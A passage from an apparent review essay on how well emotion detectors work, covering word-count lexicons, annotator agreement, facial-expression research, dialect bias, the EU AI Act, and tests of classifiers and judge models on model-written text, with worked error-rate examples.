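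However, the 0.8 might partly reflect more extreme stories. Stories about weddings and funerals are easier to tell apart than stories about two ordinary afternoons, and a wide spread of valence makes a high coefficient easier to reach. El-Tawil and colleagues report that significance barely correlated with valence in MuSE (r = 0.01), but this doesn't rule out a wider spread among significant events, because very good and very bad events would cancel out in that correlation.

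### Emotion words and mood

Psychologists have long tested lexicons against mood reports, mostly with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words from fixed lists. Many researchers have treated its counts as a measure of feeling. In 2011, for example, Golder and Macy used the emotion words in tweets to infer how people's moods change over the day.

In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on everyday speech. For a week, 185 students carried a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, they reported how much positive and negative emotion they had experienced in a given hour. Research assistants transcribed what the students said, and the researchers matched 1,579 mood reports with speech from the surrounding three hours. They asked whether a student who used more emotion words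 than usual also felt more emotion than usual.

| Compared with the student's own report | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC words for that emotion | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Ratings by people who listened to the recordings | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Total number of words spoken | 0.20 | −0.08 |

The figures are standardised coefficients, which give the change in reported mood, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the other measure. Emotion words did not predict students' reported mood. The total number of words a student spoke was a better guide, because students talked more when they felt good. The result for emotion words held under every change Sun and colleagues made to their analysis, such as requiring more speech for each mood report.

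Part of the problem is that words on the lists often have nothing to do with feeling. Warren (2019), in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, gives the example of "pretty", which counts as a positive word even in "it was pretty terrible". Another explanation is that speakers convey emotion largely through their voices, which the listeners could hear, while LIWC analyzed only the words. The samples also averaged only 177 words, so rarer kinds of emotion word may hardly have appeared.

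The result was similar for Facebook posts, which have no tone of voice. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. Participants' use of emotion words on Facebook neither predicted these reports nor was predicted by them. But human judges also rated how emotional the same posts were, and their ratings consistently predicted how participants felt, so the posts contained information about feeling that the word counts missed.

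Word counts are noisy and large samples average out noise, so Kross and colleagues used simulations to test whether collecting more data would help. With enough observations, statistically significant relationships did appear, but in three of the six models they were in the wrong direction, so more data would have made a researcher more confident of a false conclusion.

Word counts may be more useful for comparing people than for tracking changes in one person's mood. Sun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tackman and colleagues of more than 4,000 people, in which those who used more negative emotion words tended to report more depression. But the other studies they list had mixed results, and their own comparison between students found no association.

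### Annotators who agree with each other

High agreement among annotators, which papers often report to defend their labels, is weak evidence that the labels capture what the writer felt. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, by Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), shows why. Labat and colleagues told 179 Dutch speakers that they would be chatting with customer service bots, but student workers typed the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative end. After 12 conversations, which took about an hour and a half, the participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first one. Three outside annotators labelled one conversation per participant, 838 messages in all.

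The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with several annotators and can count overlapping sets of labels as partial agreement. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators and averaged 0.21 between the annotators and the participants.

Gratitude is the clearest case of annotators agreeing with each other but not with the participants. The annotators' agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.96. But of the messages that either an annotator or the participant marked as grateful, both marked only 28 percent, and the annotator alone marked 56 percent. If the participants were right, about two thirds of the annotators' "gratitude" labels were wrong. Labat and colleagues suggest that the annotators relied on explicit phrases such as "thank you", which customers also type out of politeness. The reverse happened with fear, relief and admiration,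 which only the participant reported in over 70 percent of cases.

High agreement shows that annotators respond to the same cues in the same way. Adding annotators removes individual slips, such as a misread word, but not the mistakes that everyone makes. If all readers take "thank you" as a sign of gratitude, a hundred of them will agree as closely as three, and they will all mislabel the customers who write it without feeling grateful.

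Only claims about felt emotion need the writers' own reports. For claims about perceived emotion, researchers need evidence that readers agree. Annotators' labels are also good evidence of expressed emotion, because a customer's message that ends in "thank you" expresses thanks, whatever the customer felt.

The participants' labels also have weaknesses, because participants had no training, were playing a role, and labelled the first conversation after eleven others. The annotators had training, two had typed replies in the experiment, and the third was the paper's lead author, so they probably shared an understanding of the labels that participants lacked. Annotators often marked "desire" where participants did not, perhaps because few customers think of wanting a refund as an emotion. The gap between 0.61 and 0.21 therefore includes some disagreement about what the labels mean.

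### No independent report from a model

A person's report can be wrong, but researchers can check it against other measures. Sun and colleagues found that word counts disagreed with students' mood reports, so they added listeners' ratings as a third measure. The students' reports agreed somewhat with the listeners' ratings, but the word counts did not agree usefully with either. This check worked because the three measures had separate origins; for example, a student's rating of her own happiness was not a continuation of the conversation that the device had just recorded.

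A chatbot's report about its feelings is also model text, so its wording cannot show whether the chatbot is drawing on whatever internal state produced its earlier text or only interpreting that text as any reader would. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it felt remorse when it apologised for a wrong answer. The chatbot generates its reply from a transcript that includes the apology, and another model given the same transcript could produce an equally fluent reply.

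Training can also change what a model reports about its emotions without changing the text a detector labels. Suppose a classifier labels 30 of a chatbot's 100 replies as remorseful. If the developer has trained the chatbot to deny having emotions, it will report remorse for none of them, and the classifier's precision against those reports will be 0. If the developer has trained it to talk freely about feelings, it might report remorse for all 30, and the precision would be 1. The replies and the classifier are the same in both cases, so neither figure measures how accurate the classifier is.

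Repeating Li and colleagues' experiment with models as the writers would not solve this problem. A judge model's labels might closely match the writer model's, but both would have been trained on much of the same text and might even be the same model. Their agreement could be as uninformative as the annotators' agreement about "thank you".

An evaluator therefore has no correct answers for scoring a detector of felt emotion in models. A paper that gives an error rate for detecting what a model feels must have used something else as the correct answer, such as readers' impressions or the model's own statements.

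## Failures of emotion recognition in use

Organisations have deployed or tested emotion detectors on people for surveillance, hiring, clinical diagnosis and market research, which has made it more urgent to check how well the detectors work. Researchers have most closely studied products that analyse faces, and several of the faults they found also affect software that analyses voices and text.

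### Inferring anger from a scowl

Microsoft used to sell the Emotion API, a service that labelled the emotions on people's faces. Its web page described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes the page as an example of a widespread belief and tests that belief against the published evidence.

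Barrett and colleagues looked for reliability, specificity and generality. Reliability is how often people feeling an emotion make the expected face, for example how often angry people scowl. Specificity is how rarely people make that face when they don't feel the emotion, such as when they are concentrating. Generality is whether both hold across situations and cultures. Barrett and colleagues say that studies almost never address a fourth requirement, validity, which is that the face justifies a conclusion about what the person feels.

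People did not reliably make the face expected for an emotion. A meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants found the expected face in 19 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 25 percent for any single emotion. Barrett put the rate of scowling in anger at about 25 percent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) discusses a later meta-analysis that found full or partial scowls in about 35 percent of angry episodes.

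Specificity is mostly unknown because few studies report how often people make the expected face when they don't feel the relevant emotion. One study that reported this used photographs of professional actors portraying dramatic scenes, and the false positive rate for scowls as a sign of anger was 48 percent.

Software that labels a scowling person as angry needs the probability of anger given a scowl, which also depends on how common anger is:

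P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments in meetings, and the person on screen is angry in 100 of them. If people scowl in 35 percent of the angry moments and 10 percent of the others, the camera records 35 scowls when people are angry and 90 when they aren't, so only 28 percent of the scowls come from angry people. If people scowled in 48 percent of the other moments, which is the actors' false positive rate, the figure would be about 7 percent, though people in meetings presumably scowl less than actors in dramatic scenes.

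The evidence that people across cultures recognize the same emotions in faces depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In a meta-analysis that Barrett cites, 95 percent of studies had participants choose from a short list of answers. Western participants chose the expected answer about 85 percent of the time, and participants from cultures less similar to Western ones did so about 72 percent of the time. Answers vary far more when people describe a face in their own words. A short list also lets people work out an answer by elimination. In one experiment, American children matched an invented expression, a face puffed up like a blowfish, to the made-up word "pax" about as well as they matched supposedly universal expressions to their names. The GoEmotions raters also chose from a list, although a much longer one.

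### The case for richer categories

In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in the same journal that testing six emotions does not test facial expression in general. They argue that people reliably distinguish dozens of emotions when researchers study the body and voice as well as the face, and include expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

The best support for this view came later. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 facial reactions to videos, mostly by viewers in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what viewers said they felt. This is stronger evidence than agreement among observers. But the study also found "massive individual differences" in experience, and a pattern across thousands of reactions may be little help in interpreting one face.

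Barrett's main objection to this line of research is that the researchers' own beliefs influence which expressions they collect. Her example is an earlier study by Cowen and colleagues, in which English-speaking raters in India labelled the emotions in video clips. A neural network trained on those labels then classified faces in millions of videos from around the world, with no way to check what the people in them felt. Witkower and colleagues counter that the links between faces and emotions are larger than most effects in personality and social psychology. Barrett replies that effects of this size still allow many false positives and false negatives. Both points can be true, since a link that is large by the standards of psychology research can still be far too weak for judging a job applicant.

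Context often matters more than the face when people judge emotion. Barrett shows a photograph of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror, but the full picture shows Serena Williams celebrating a win at the 2008 US Open. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau et al., 2021), which produced the false positive rate for scowls, also tested the effect of context. The actors used varied faces for the same emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. Separate groups of participants rated the faces alone, the written scenarios alone, or both together. The scenario ratings predicted the combined ratings better than the face ratings did.

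### Commercial face readers

Published accuracy figures for commercial face-reading software had often been much higher than this research would suggest. Emotient's Facet scored 97 percent on standard photographs of posed expressions, but 63 percent on videos of people imitating real-life expressions. Its predecessor scored 89 percent on intense expressions and 21 percent on subtle ones, while people scored 88 and 79 percent.

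Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) cite these results in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* and report a broader test of their own. They gave eight products and 14 people the same 937 short videos. About half showed people posing one of six emotions on request, and the rest showed students reacting to film and television clips. People chose the expected label 72 percent of the time. The products did so between 48 and 62 percent of the time, with Facet scoring highest and Microsoft's product at 53 percent. The two best products came close to people on posed expressions, but most products did worse on the spontaneous ones.

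The spontaneous half of the test has two serious weaknesses. The creators of the video collection labeled the emotion in each clip themselves, so "accuracy" there means agreement with their opinion. Only three clips were labeled as anger and 13 as fear, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the products detect spontaneous anger, which a security service or an employer might most want to know.

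In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred emotional states and attributes such as gender and age. It closed them to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, gave the reasons in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022): experts do not agree on a definition of emotion, inferences may not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups, and the technology raises privacy concerns. More varied training data might have improved generalisation, but it would not have produced an agreed definition of emotion, and a more accurate product might have made the privacy problem worse.

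### From acted to spontaneous speech

Speech researchers had encountered the difference between posed and spontaneous emotion years earlier. For *A Database of German Emotional Speech* (2005), Burkhardt and colleagues recorded ten actors speaking everyday sentences in six emotions and a neutral tone. They kept only recordings in which more than 80 percent of listeners recognised the intended emotion and more than 60 percent found it natural. Classifiers later reached accuracies of 80 percent or more on this collection.

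Schuller, Steidl and Batliner set a harder task in *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge*. They used recordings of German children talking to a robot dog that sometimes disobeyed them. Their baseline system averaged 38 percent recall over five categories, where guessing would give 20 percent. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the speakers were children and the categories were different, and both scores are old. But much of the drop comes from how the recordings were made and selected. Actors aim for one strong emotion, and researchers then discard the recordings that listeners find unclear. Children annoyed with a robot express weak or mixed feelings, and the unclear recordings are kept. Newer models narrow some of this gap, although El-Tawil and colleagues' audio detector still failed to match speakers' own reports of their activation.

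### Anger in African American English

Emotion detectors for text can make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018), Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in a name or a gendered word. More than three quarters of the systems tended to give higher scores to sentences about one race or gender, and many rated sentences with African American names as angrier. The differences were usually small, but the name or gendered word must have caused them, since nothing else in the sentences changed.

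Much larger errors appear when wording varies with the group. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. The researchers scored each tweet for features of African American English, such as "he ain't got no car". They collected emotion labels for 875 tweets, about half of which had many such features. For that half, they used only labels from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. They then measured how often each detector found anger that the annotators had not.

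SpanEmo, a popular trained classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 25 percent on tweets with few dialect features and 60 percent on tweets with many. The rate was 2.3 times as high on dialect-heavy tweets for a classifier trained on GoEmotions, and 2.8 times as high for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge model. GPT-4o-mini made fewer false detections of anger overall than SpanEmo, so its absolute gap was smaller despite the larger ratio. It also missed joy four times as often in the dialect-heavy tweets.

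Profanity explains part of this. In African American English, a swear word can simply intensify a phrase or stand in for a pronoun, and "you're a fool" may be friendly banter. Labels from the detectors and from annotators who did not speak the dialect depended more on profanity than the fluent annotators' labels did. The detectors also generally agreed more with the non-speakers than with the fluent annotators, except on love.

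The exact figures are uncertain. Only three annotators were fluent in the dialect, and each dialect-heavy tweet had labels from one or two of them, while the other tweets had 3.4 annotators on average. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present if a trained classifier scored it at 0.05 or more, instead of the usual 0.5, which probably raised SpanEmo's false positives on all tweets. But GPT-4o-mini used no threshold and still had the largest ratio. The fluent annotators also identified more of every emotion except disgust than the other annotators did, so they weren't simply reluctant to mark anger.

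These errors can add up to false conclusions about whole communities. Across Los Angeles neighbourhoods, the share of African American residents had a median correlation of 0.27 with predicted anger. Real differences in mood could explain some of that correlation, and nobody labelled enough tweets to check by comparing neighbourhoods directly. But a health department using these detectors to map wellbeing could mistake a dialect for hostility. Changing the training data helped only a little. Latimer, a GPT-based model fine-tuned on more diverse writing, still had a ratio of 2.6 for false anger.

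### Transcripts and ChatGPT conversations

Turning speech into text removes the tone of voice and can add errors. Chirowski, Czerniak and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Is Not Enough*, transcribed dialogue from the cooking competition MasterChef Polska, translated it into English and classified each sentence on its own. Students had labelled the 791 test sentences with access to the original recordings. The best classifier labelled 75.5 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with the 52 percent it would have scored by labelling every sentence "surprise". It missed 18 of the 35 angry sentences, most often labelling them joy or surprise, presumably because excited and furious people use similarly intense words. Translation caused nearly a tenth of all errors. For example, the software sometimes translated "granat", here a pomegranate, as "grenade", which the classifier could take for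 a sign of fear or anger.

Chirowski and colleagues conclude that better text models cannot overcome these limits. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they did not test a classifier that also had the audio or one that had the surrounding dialogue. In their pomegranate example, a few more lines about cooking might have been enough.

The largest study of emotion in chatbot use avoids the problem of judging sentences in isolation. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used prompted language-model classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Some classifiers checked whole conversations for broad themes such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. Others checked individual messages or exchanges for specific behaviour, such as a user calling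 the chatbot by a pet name. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues.

To protect users' privacy, nobody read these conversations, so the researchers could not check the classifiers' labels against human readings of the same text. In both a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 participants, very heavy use went with more self-reported signs of dependence. These self-reports support that link without relying on the classifiers, but they don't show how often a conversation labelled "lonely" came from a lonely person.

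Comparisons between groups of users need particular care. People who typed to ChatGPT showed more emotional cues per message than people who spoke to it. The difference may be real, but we would also expect it from a classifier that works on words and misses vocal cues such as a shaky voice. Dialect could distort comparisons too, given the errors that Dorn and colleagues found in another OpenAI model.

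### The European ban and its exception for text

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the "limited reliability", "lack of specificity" and "limited generalisability" of such systems, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues list. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education.

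The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Faces, voices and typing rhythm count, but the content of written text does not. As an example of what remains legal, the guidelines describe software that infers emotion from an article to determine its style or tone. The ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger through their voices but not from running a sentiment classifier on their written messages, though data protection law might prevent that.

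The preamble's scientific reasons for the ban also apply to text. Dorn and colleagues' results, which involved no biometric data, are a clear case of poor specificity and generality. The exception for text reflects lawmakers' choice about the ban's scope, so a company cannot cite it as evidence that text detectors work. The ban also covers only the emotions of people, so it does not apply to researchers who score a chatbot's own replies.

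### What text detectors inherit

Text data can also be posed. Sofroniew and colleagues found their emotion directions using stories written to convey one chosen emotion, which is close to asking an actor for an angry face. GoEmotions uses spontaneous comments, but it excludes every label that only one rater chose, much as Burkhardt and colleagues dropped recordings that listeners found unclear. A classifier tested on the remaining data will encounter more ambiguous cases in use than it did in testing.

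An evaluator can restore lost context by giving a judge model the whole conversation, but the judge might then rely too much on that context. When Le Mau and colleagues' participants had both a scenario and a face, they relied more on the scenario. Similarly, a judge model might rate a chatbot as frustrated because a user has rejected its answer seven times, whatever the chatbot wrote. An evaluator can test for this by replacing the chatbot's reply with a neutral one and checking whether the frustration score falls.

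Measuring group bias in emotion recognition requires labels from people who know how the group uses language. It is less clear who could provide such labels for a chatbot's habitual apologies.

The remaining fault, treating a sign of an emotion as the emotional state itself, is partly a matter of wording. Barrett and colleagues advise researchers to write "scowl" instead of "expression of anger", and "agreement" instead of "accuracy" when the only standard is other people's judgment. For text, Mohammad similarly advises reporting the use of anger words rather than anger.

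## Experiments that test detectors on model-written text

Detectors often fail on faces, voices and dialects that differ from their training data, so they could well fail on model text too. Researchers can test this by having models write texts that should convey a known emotion, then counting how often a detector identifies it. The largest such test found almost complete failure, but its design leaves the cause unclear.

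### Training on one source and testing on the other

In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six language models write tweets in ten categories, which include irony and sarcasm as well as emotions such as joy and fear. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Medium, LLaMA 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Jais, which was built for Arabic. Each model wrote 1,000 tweets per category, for a total of 60,000 across all six. Alsadhan prompted them to write about an everyday topic, at a length typical of the human texts, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym.

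The human texts came from four public datasets. Alsadhan trained BERT classifiers to choose one of the ten labels, using human text, model text or both, and tested each classifier on both sources:

| Training text | F1 on human text | F1 on model text |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Model | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Guessing at random among ten equally common labels would give an F1 of about 0.10, so a score of 0.18 is close to useless. Alsadhan concludes that language models "encode affective signals differently from humans". On this reading, models write angry tweets in their own consistent way, which a classifier trained only on human text doesn't recognise. That would undermine any study that runs such a classifier on model text, including those behind published claims that models are emotionally flat.

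### Other explanations for the drop

The ban on emotion words is an obvious alternative. It applied to the models but not to the people, who could write "so angry at my landlord" and give the classifier an easy cue. A classifier trained on such texts will rely on words like "angry", and it may fail on any text without them, whoever the author is. (Researchers who study probes use keyword-free texts for this reason, to check that a probe responds to more than words.)

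The ban could also explain a strange result from LIWC, the word-counting program, whose Tone score is high for positive wording and low for negative wording. The human anger texts scored 1, while GPT-4o's scored 93 and DeepSeek's 94. Alsadhan treats this as a failure of emotional realism, but a writer who can't use "angry" or "furious" may turn to sarcasm, as in this invented tweet: "Love waiting forty minutes for a bus that drives straight past. Brilliant service." A program that counts "love" and "brilliant" as positive words will give it a high score, though most readers won't find it cheerful. The ban doesn't always have this effect, since the disgust texts by Gemini and Mistral scored about 1.

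It is also unclear which emotions the human training data cover. Alsadhan writes that the four datasets cover all ten categories, but the labels listed for them don't include disgust, trust or anticipation. If the training data lacked these three, the classifier could never choose them, and its best possible F1 on the model tweets would be about 0.64. That is far above 0.18, so missing labels alone can't explain the result. The labels may not have been missing, because Alsadhan also reports scores for all three emotions from classifiers trained on human text, including an F1 of 0.75 for GPT-4o's disgust tweets. Those classifiers must have had human examples of the three emotions, but Alsadhan doesn't explain where the examples came from.

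Different labels also seem to have come from different kinds of writing. LIWC's Authentic score is high for personal, self-disclosing text. The human texts for anger, sadness, joy, fear and surprise all scored 98 or 99, while those for disgust, irony, sarcasm and anticipation scored between 23 and 42. The five high-scoring labels probably came from one or two datasets of personal statements and the others from elsewhere, since people are unlikely to write that much less personally when they are disgusted than when they are angry. If so, a classifier could reach 0.77 on human text partly by recognising which dataset a text came from, which wouldn't help it on model tweets.

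The scores for individual emotions fit this suspicion. F1 on GPT-4o's tweets averaged only 0.14 across the ten labels. Since disgust alone scored 0.75, the other nine must have averaged about 0.07, which is worse than guessing. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o expresses disgust much as people do but nearly every other emotion in ways they don't. A classifier that had learned the quirks of its datasets could easily produce this pattern.

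Another weakness is that nobody read the tweets to check which emotion they conveyed. The "correct" label for each tweet was the emotion requested in the prompt. If a model was asked for anticipation but wrote a tweet that any reader would call joyful, the classifier was marked wrong for labeling it as joy.

Alsadhan's other results don't settle the matter. Classifiers trained on model text did well on model text, with an F1 of 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for LLaMA, but either consistent emotional cues or repeated topics would explain this. A model that answers the same prompt 1,000 times may keep writing about the same subjects, such as noises at night for fear, and Alsadhan acknowledges that topics could have correlated with labels. The classifier trained on both human and model text did almost as well on each as a classifier trained only on that kind, but it may not have used the same cues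 for both. Another BERT classifier could tell human from model text with an F1 of 0.97, so the jointly trained one could have learned separate rules for each.

In the same paper, Alsadhan repeated the experiment with personality traits in Arabic, again forbidding the models to name the trait, and transfer didn't collapse. A classifier trained on human text scored 0.45 on human text and 0.54 on model text. The human texts all came from one dataset, so the mixture of datasets may explain the failure in English. The evidence for this is weak, because the task was different, the dataset was small, and chance scores are higher when each trait is a yes-or-no question.

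### A control that would separate the explanations

The missing comparison is human text written under the same conditions as the model text. An experimenter could give people Alsadhan's prompt, with and without the ban, and also give models the prompt without the ban. Readers would label every tweet, and the experimenter would drop those that failed to convey the intended emotion. The explanations then predict different scores for the classifier trained on the original human datasets:

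| Test tweets | If the ban caused the drop | If models express emotion differently | If the classifier learned quirks of its datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no ban | high F1 | high F1 | low F1 |
| People, with ban | low F1 | high F1 | low F1 |
| Models, no ban | high F1 | low F1 | low F1 |

More than one cause probably contributes, so the size of each drop would show each cause's share. Only what remains when people and models write under the same rules could support Alsadhan's conclusion.

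An easier check would be to paraphrase the tweets and run the emotion classifier on them again. When Alsadhan ran English texts through QuillBot, a rewriting tool, the share of model texts that the authorship classifier recognised as model-written fell from 95 to 34 percent, so rewriting evidently removes much of what makes model text recognisable. If the emotion classifier did much better on the rewritten tweets, general style would be a more likely cause of its original errors than emotion.

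### Model text that people have labelled

Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026), in *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, asked readers to label the emotion in model-written text. The source texts were transcripts of short YouTube clips, mostly book and film reviews, that already had emotion labels. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and two versions of Llama, rewrote each transcript to remove its emotion, then rewrote the neutral version to restore the original emotion without naming it. Five people labelled each of 1,385 finished texts, choosing from six emotions and "neutral". Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.45 depending on the model.

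Readers often saw a different emotion from the one requested. Their majority choices had an F1 of 0.72 against the requested labels for GPT-4.1's texts and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini's, the lowest of the five models. So if a detector's label differs from the requested emotion, as in Alsadhan's experiment, the model may have written the wrong emotion, or the detector may have mislabeled the right one.

The models also labelled the texts themselves, so this is a test of judge models. Each did better on generated text (F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.74) than on the original human transcripts (0.29 to 0.49). Alsadhan's result would suggest the opposite. Model text is evidently not hard for every detector, even when the writer can't name the emotion.

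The difference probably has several causes. The ban was looser, covering only the emotion word itself and not its synonyms, so the models used phrases like "eager curiosity". Each model was also judging its own writing and may have recognised its own habits. Finally, the human transcripts are difficult to classify, because people reviewing books on YouTube express their feelings less obviously than a model told to add emotion. *Embedding Analogies for Evaluating Emotion in LLM-Generated Utterances* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2025), an earlier paper, tested four existing detectors on the same collection, and the best reached an F1 of only 0.36.

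A judge model can also mislabel text because it is familiar with its own style. One transcript expressed a preference for light-hearted stories, and GPT-4.1's rewrite added "a gentle smile or a comforting warmth". GPT-4.1 labelled the result as contentment, the requested emotion, but all five readers chose neutral. Jafari and colleagues present this as a case of stable predictions. However, GPT-4.1's consistency with itself did not make its label match the readers' judgment.

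Evaluators who want emotionally neutral text for a comparison can't assume that a text is neutral just because a model was told to make it so. Readers judged only 54 of GPT-4.1's 84 neutralised texts to be neutral, although they knew that a program had tried to remove the emotion. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 76.

### Correlations between averages

The main claim of *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation* is that models which recognise emotion well don't necessarily write it well. Across the five models, recognition scores on human text and on generated text correlated at 0.96, but recognition and writing scores correlated at only about 0.70.

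Each of these correlations is calculated from five points, one per model, so the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.70 is wide, running from roughly −0.5 to 0.98. The data therefore don't show that the true correlation is below 0.96. The result also depends on the score used. The 0.70 comes from a measure that penalises confusing joy with disgust more than confusing joy with contentment, while the ordinary F1 scores in the same paper give correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 between writing and the other measures. Recognition and writing may well be separate abilities, but five models are too few to establish that.

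The same problem affects a result in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Emotional Text Generation in LLMs* (2026), in which the same three researchers compared 13 automatic metrics with human evaluations of texts from five models. The best metric, which uses OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to recognise the emotion in a text, had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the human evaluations. The abstract does not specify whether this correlation is across texts or models, but it is almost certainly across the five models' average scores, as in the companion study. If readers agreed only about as well as they did in that study, even a perfect judge's correlation with their ratings of single texts could not be much above 0.9.

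An automatic metric can correlate almost perfectly with readers' judgments across averages and still make many errors on individual texts. Suppose five models each write 100 texts, and readers find the requested emotion in 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 of them. If the metric gives the same five totals, the correlation is 1. But for the first model, the 60 texts identified by readers and the 60 identified by the metric could have as few as 20 in common. The metric would work for ranking models on this task, but an evaluator could not use it to find the distressed replies in a set of transcripts.

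Another metric in the same benchmark, the emotion absolute score, also relied on GPT-5-nano but correlated negatively with the human evaluations. Jafari and colleagues had earlier criticised a score of that name because it came straight from a model's answer to a scoring prompt and nobody had validated it. With five models, the negative correlation could be due to chance. But the contrast suggests that evidence that a judge model is good at naming emotions doesn't validate its ratings of their intensity, which need a separate check.

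Diallo and colleagues used a trained classifier to measure the intensity of emotion in model-written text. They made a model based on Llama 3 write more emotionally by adding a direction for one emotion to its activations, scaled by a factor that they varied in eight steps from 0 to 0.35. Ten people rated each text from 0 to 7 on six emotions, and a classifier built on DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of BERT, scored the same texts.

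| Target emotion | Readers' rating, no steering → strongest steering | Correlation of readers and classifier | Reliability of a single reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 → 4.86 | 0.985 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 0.85 → 4.80 | 0.973 | 0.36 |
| Sadness | 1.35 → 3.54 | 0.971 | 0.24 |
| Joy | 2.57 → 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.42 |
| Anger | 0.91 → 3.10 | 0.758 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 1.47 → 1.18 | 0.157 | 0.05 |

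The average correlation of 0.776 is weaker support for the classifier than it looks, because each correlation compares eight averages, one per steering strength, taken over all prompts and readers. Any two measures that mostly rise with steering will correlate strongly. The abstract describes the correlation as agreement about quality, but the readers rated emotion. The last column gives the consistency of individual ratings, which is low throughout (1 would be perfect). The high agreement that the researchers report appears only after averaging ten readers, and for surprise it doesn't appear even then.

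The correlation for anger is 0.758 because readers' ratings and the classifier's scores both rose with steering, but it hides that the classifier scored the angriest texts higher for disgust than for anger. Under the strongest steering, readers' anger ratings more than tripled, while the classifier's average anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. Its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Readers also saw some disgust in these texts, so the classifier wasn't entirely wrong, but an evaluator who relied on it would report disgust and miss most of the anger.

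The classifier also made emotions look more separate than readers found them. When the model was steered towards anger, readers also reported more sadness and a little more fear, while the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell. Diallo and colleagues call the classifier highly selective. This is partly because its scores are probabilities that add up to a fixed total, so a large rise in one has to lower others. Readers and the classifier disagreed about joy even before any steering. Readers rated the model's ordinary text 2.57 out of 7 for joy on average, while the classifier scored it near zero. Studies that use such a classifier to compare the warmth of models and people could miss the mild cheerfulness that readers notice in ordinary chatbot prose.

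Checks on single texts are rarer. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) includes one, in which two people scored a sample of ten responses per emotion from 0 to 100 and agreed well (correlation 0.826). The paper also cites a correlation of 0.773 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that GPT-4o is an objective stand-in for human evaluation. Like the agreement between Soligo and colleagues' two judges, this correlation shows only that the models score alike.

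### How error rates create a false gap

Whatever the cause, these experiments show that a detector can have very different error rates on human and model text. This can create a false gap between people and models, as in the invented comparison of forum comments and chatbot replies. A short formula gives the size of this gap.

Suppose that a share *t* of texts is truly angry, according to readers. The detector labels a text as angry in two situations. It catches some of the truly angry texts, which adds sensitivity × *t* to the total. It also wrongly flags some of the others. These make up 1 − *t* of the collection, and the detector flags 1 − specificity of them. The rate that a study observes is therefore:

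observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Now let 40 percent of texts be angry in both sources. On human text, the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so the observed rate is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.38. On model text, it misses more anger but raises fewer false alarms, with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95. The observed rate is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.19. For 1,000 texts from each source, the counts look like this:

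| | Human text | Model text |
|---|---|---|
| Truly angry | 400 | 400 |
| Angry and flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Not angry but flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Total flagged | 380 | 190 |
| Share of flagged texts that are truly angry | 84% | 84% |

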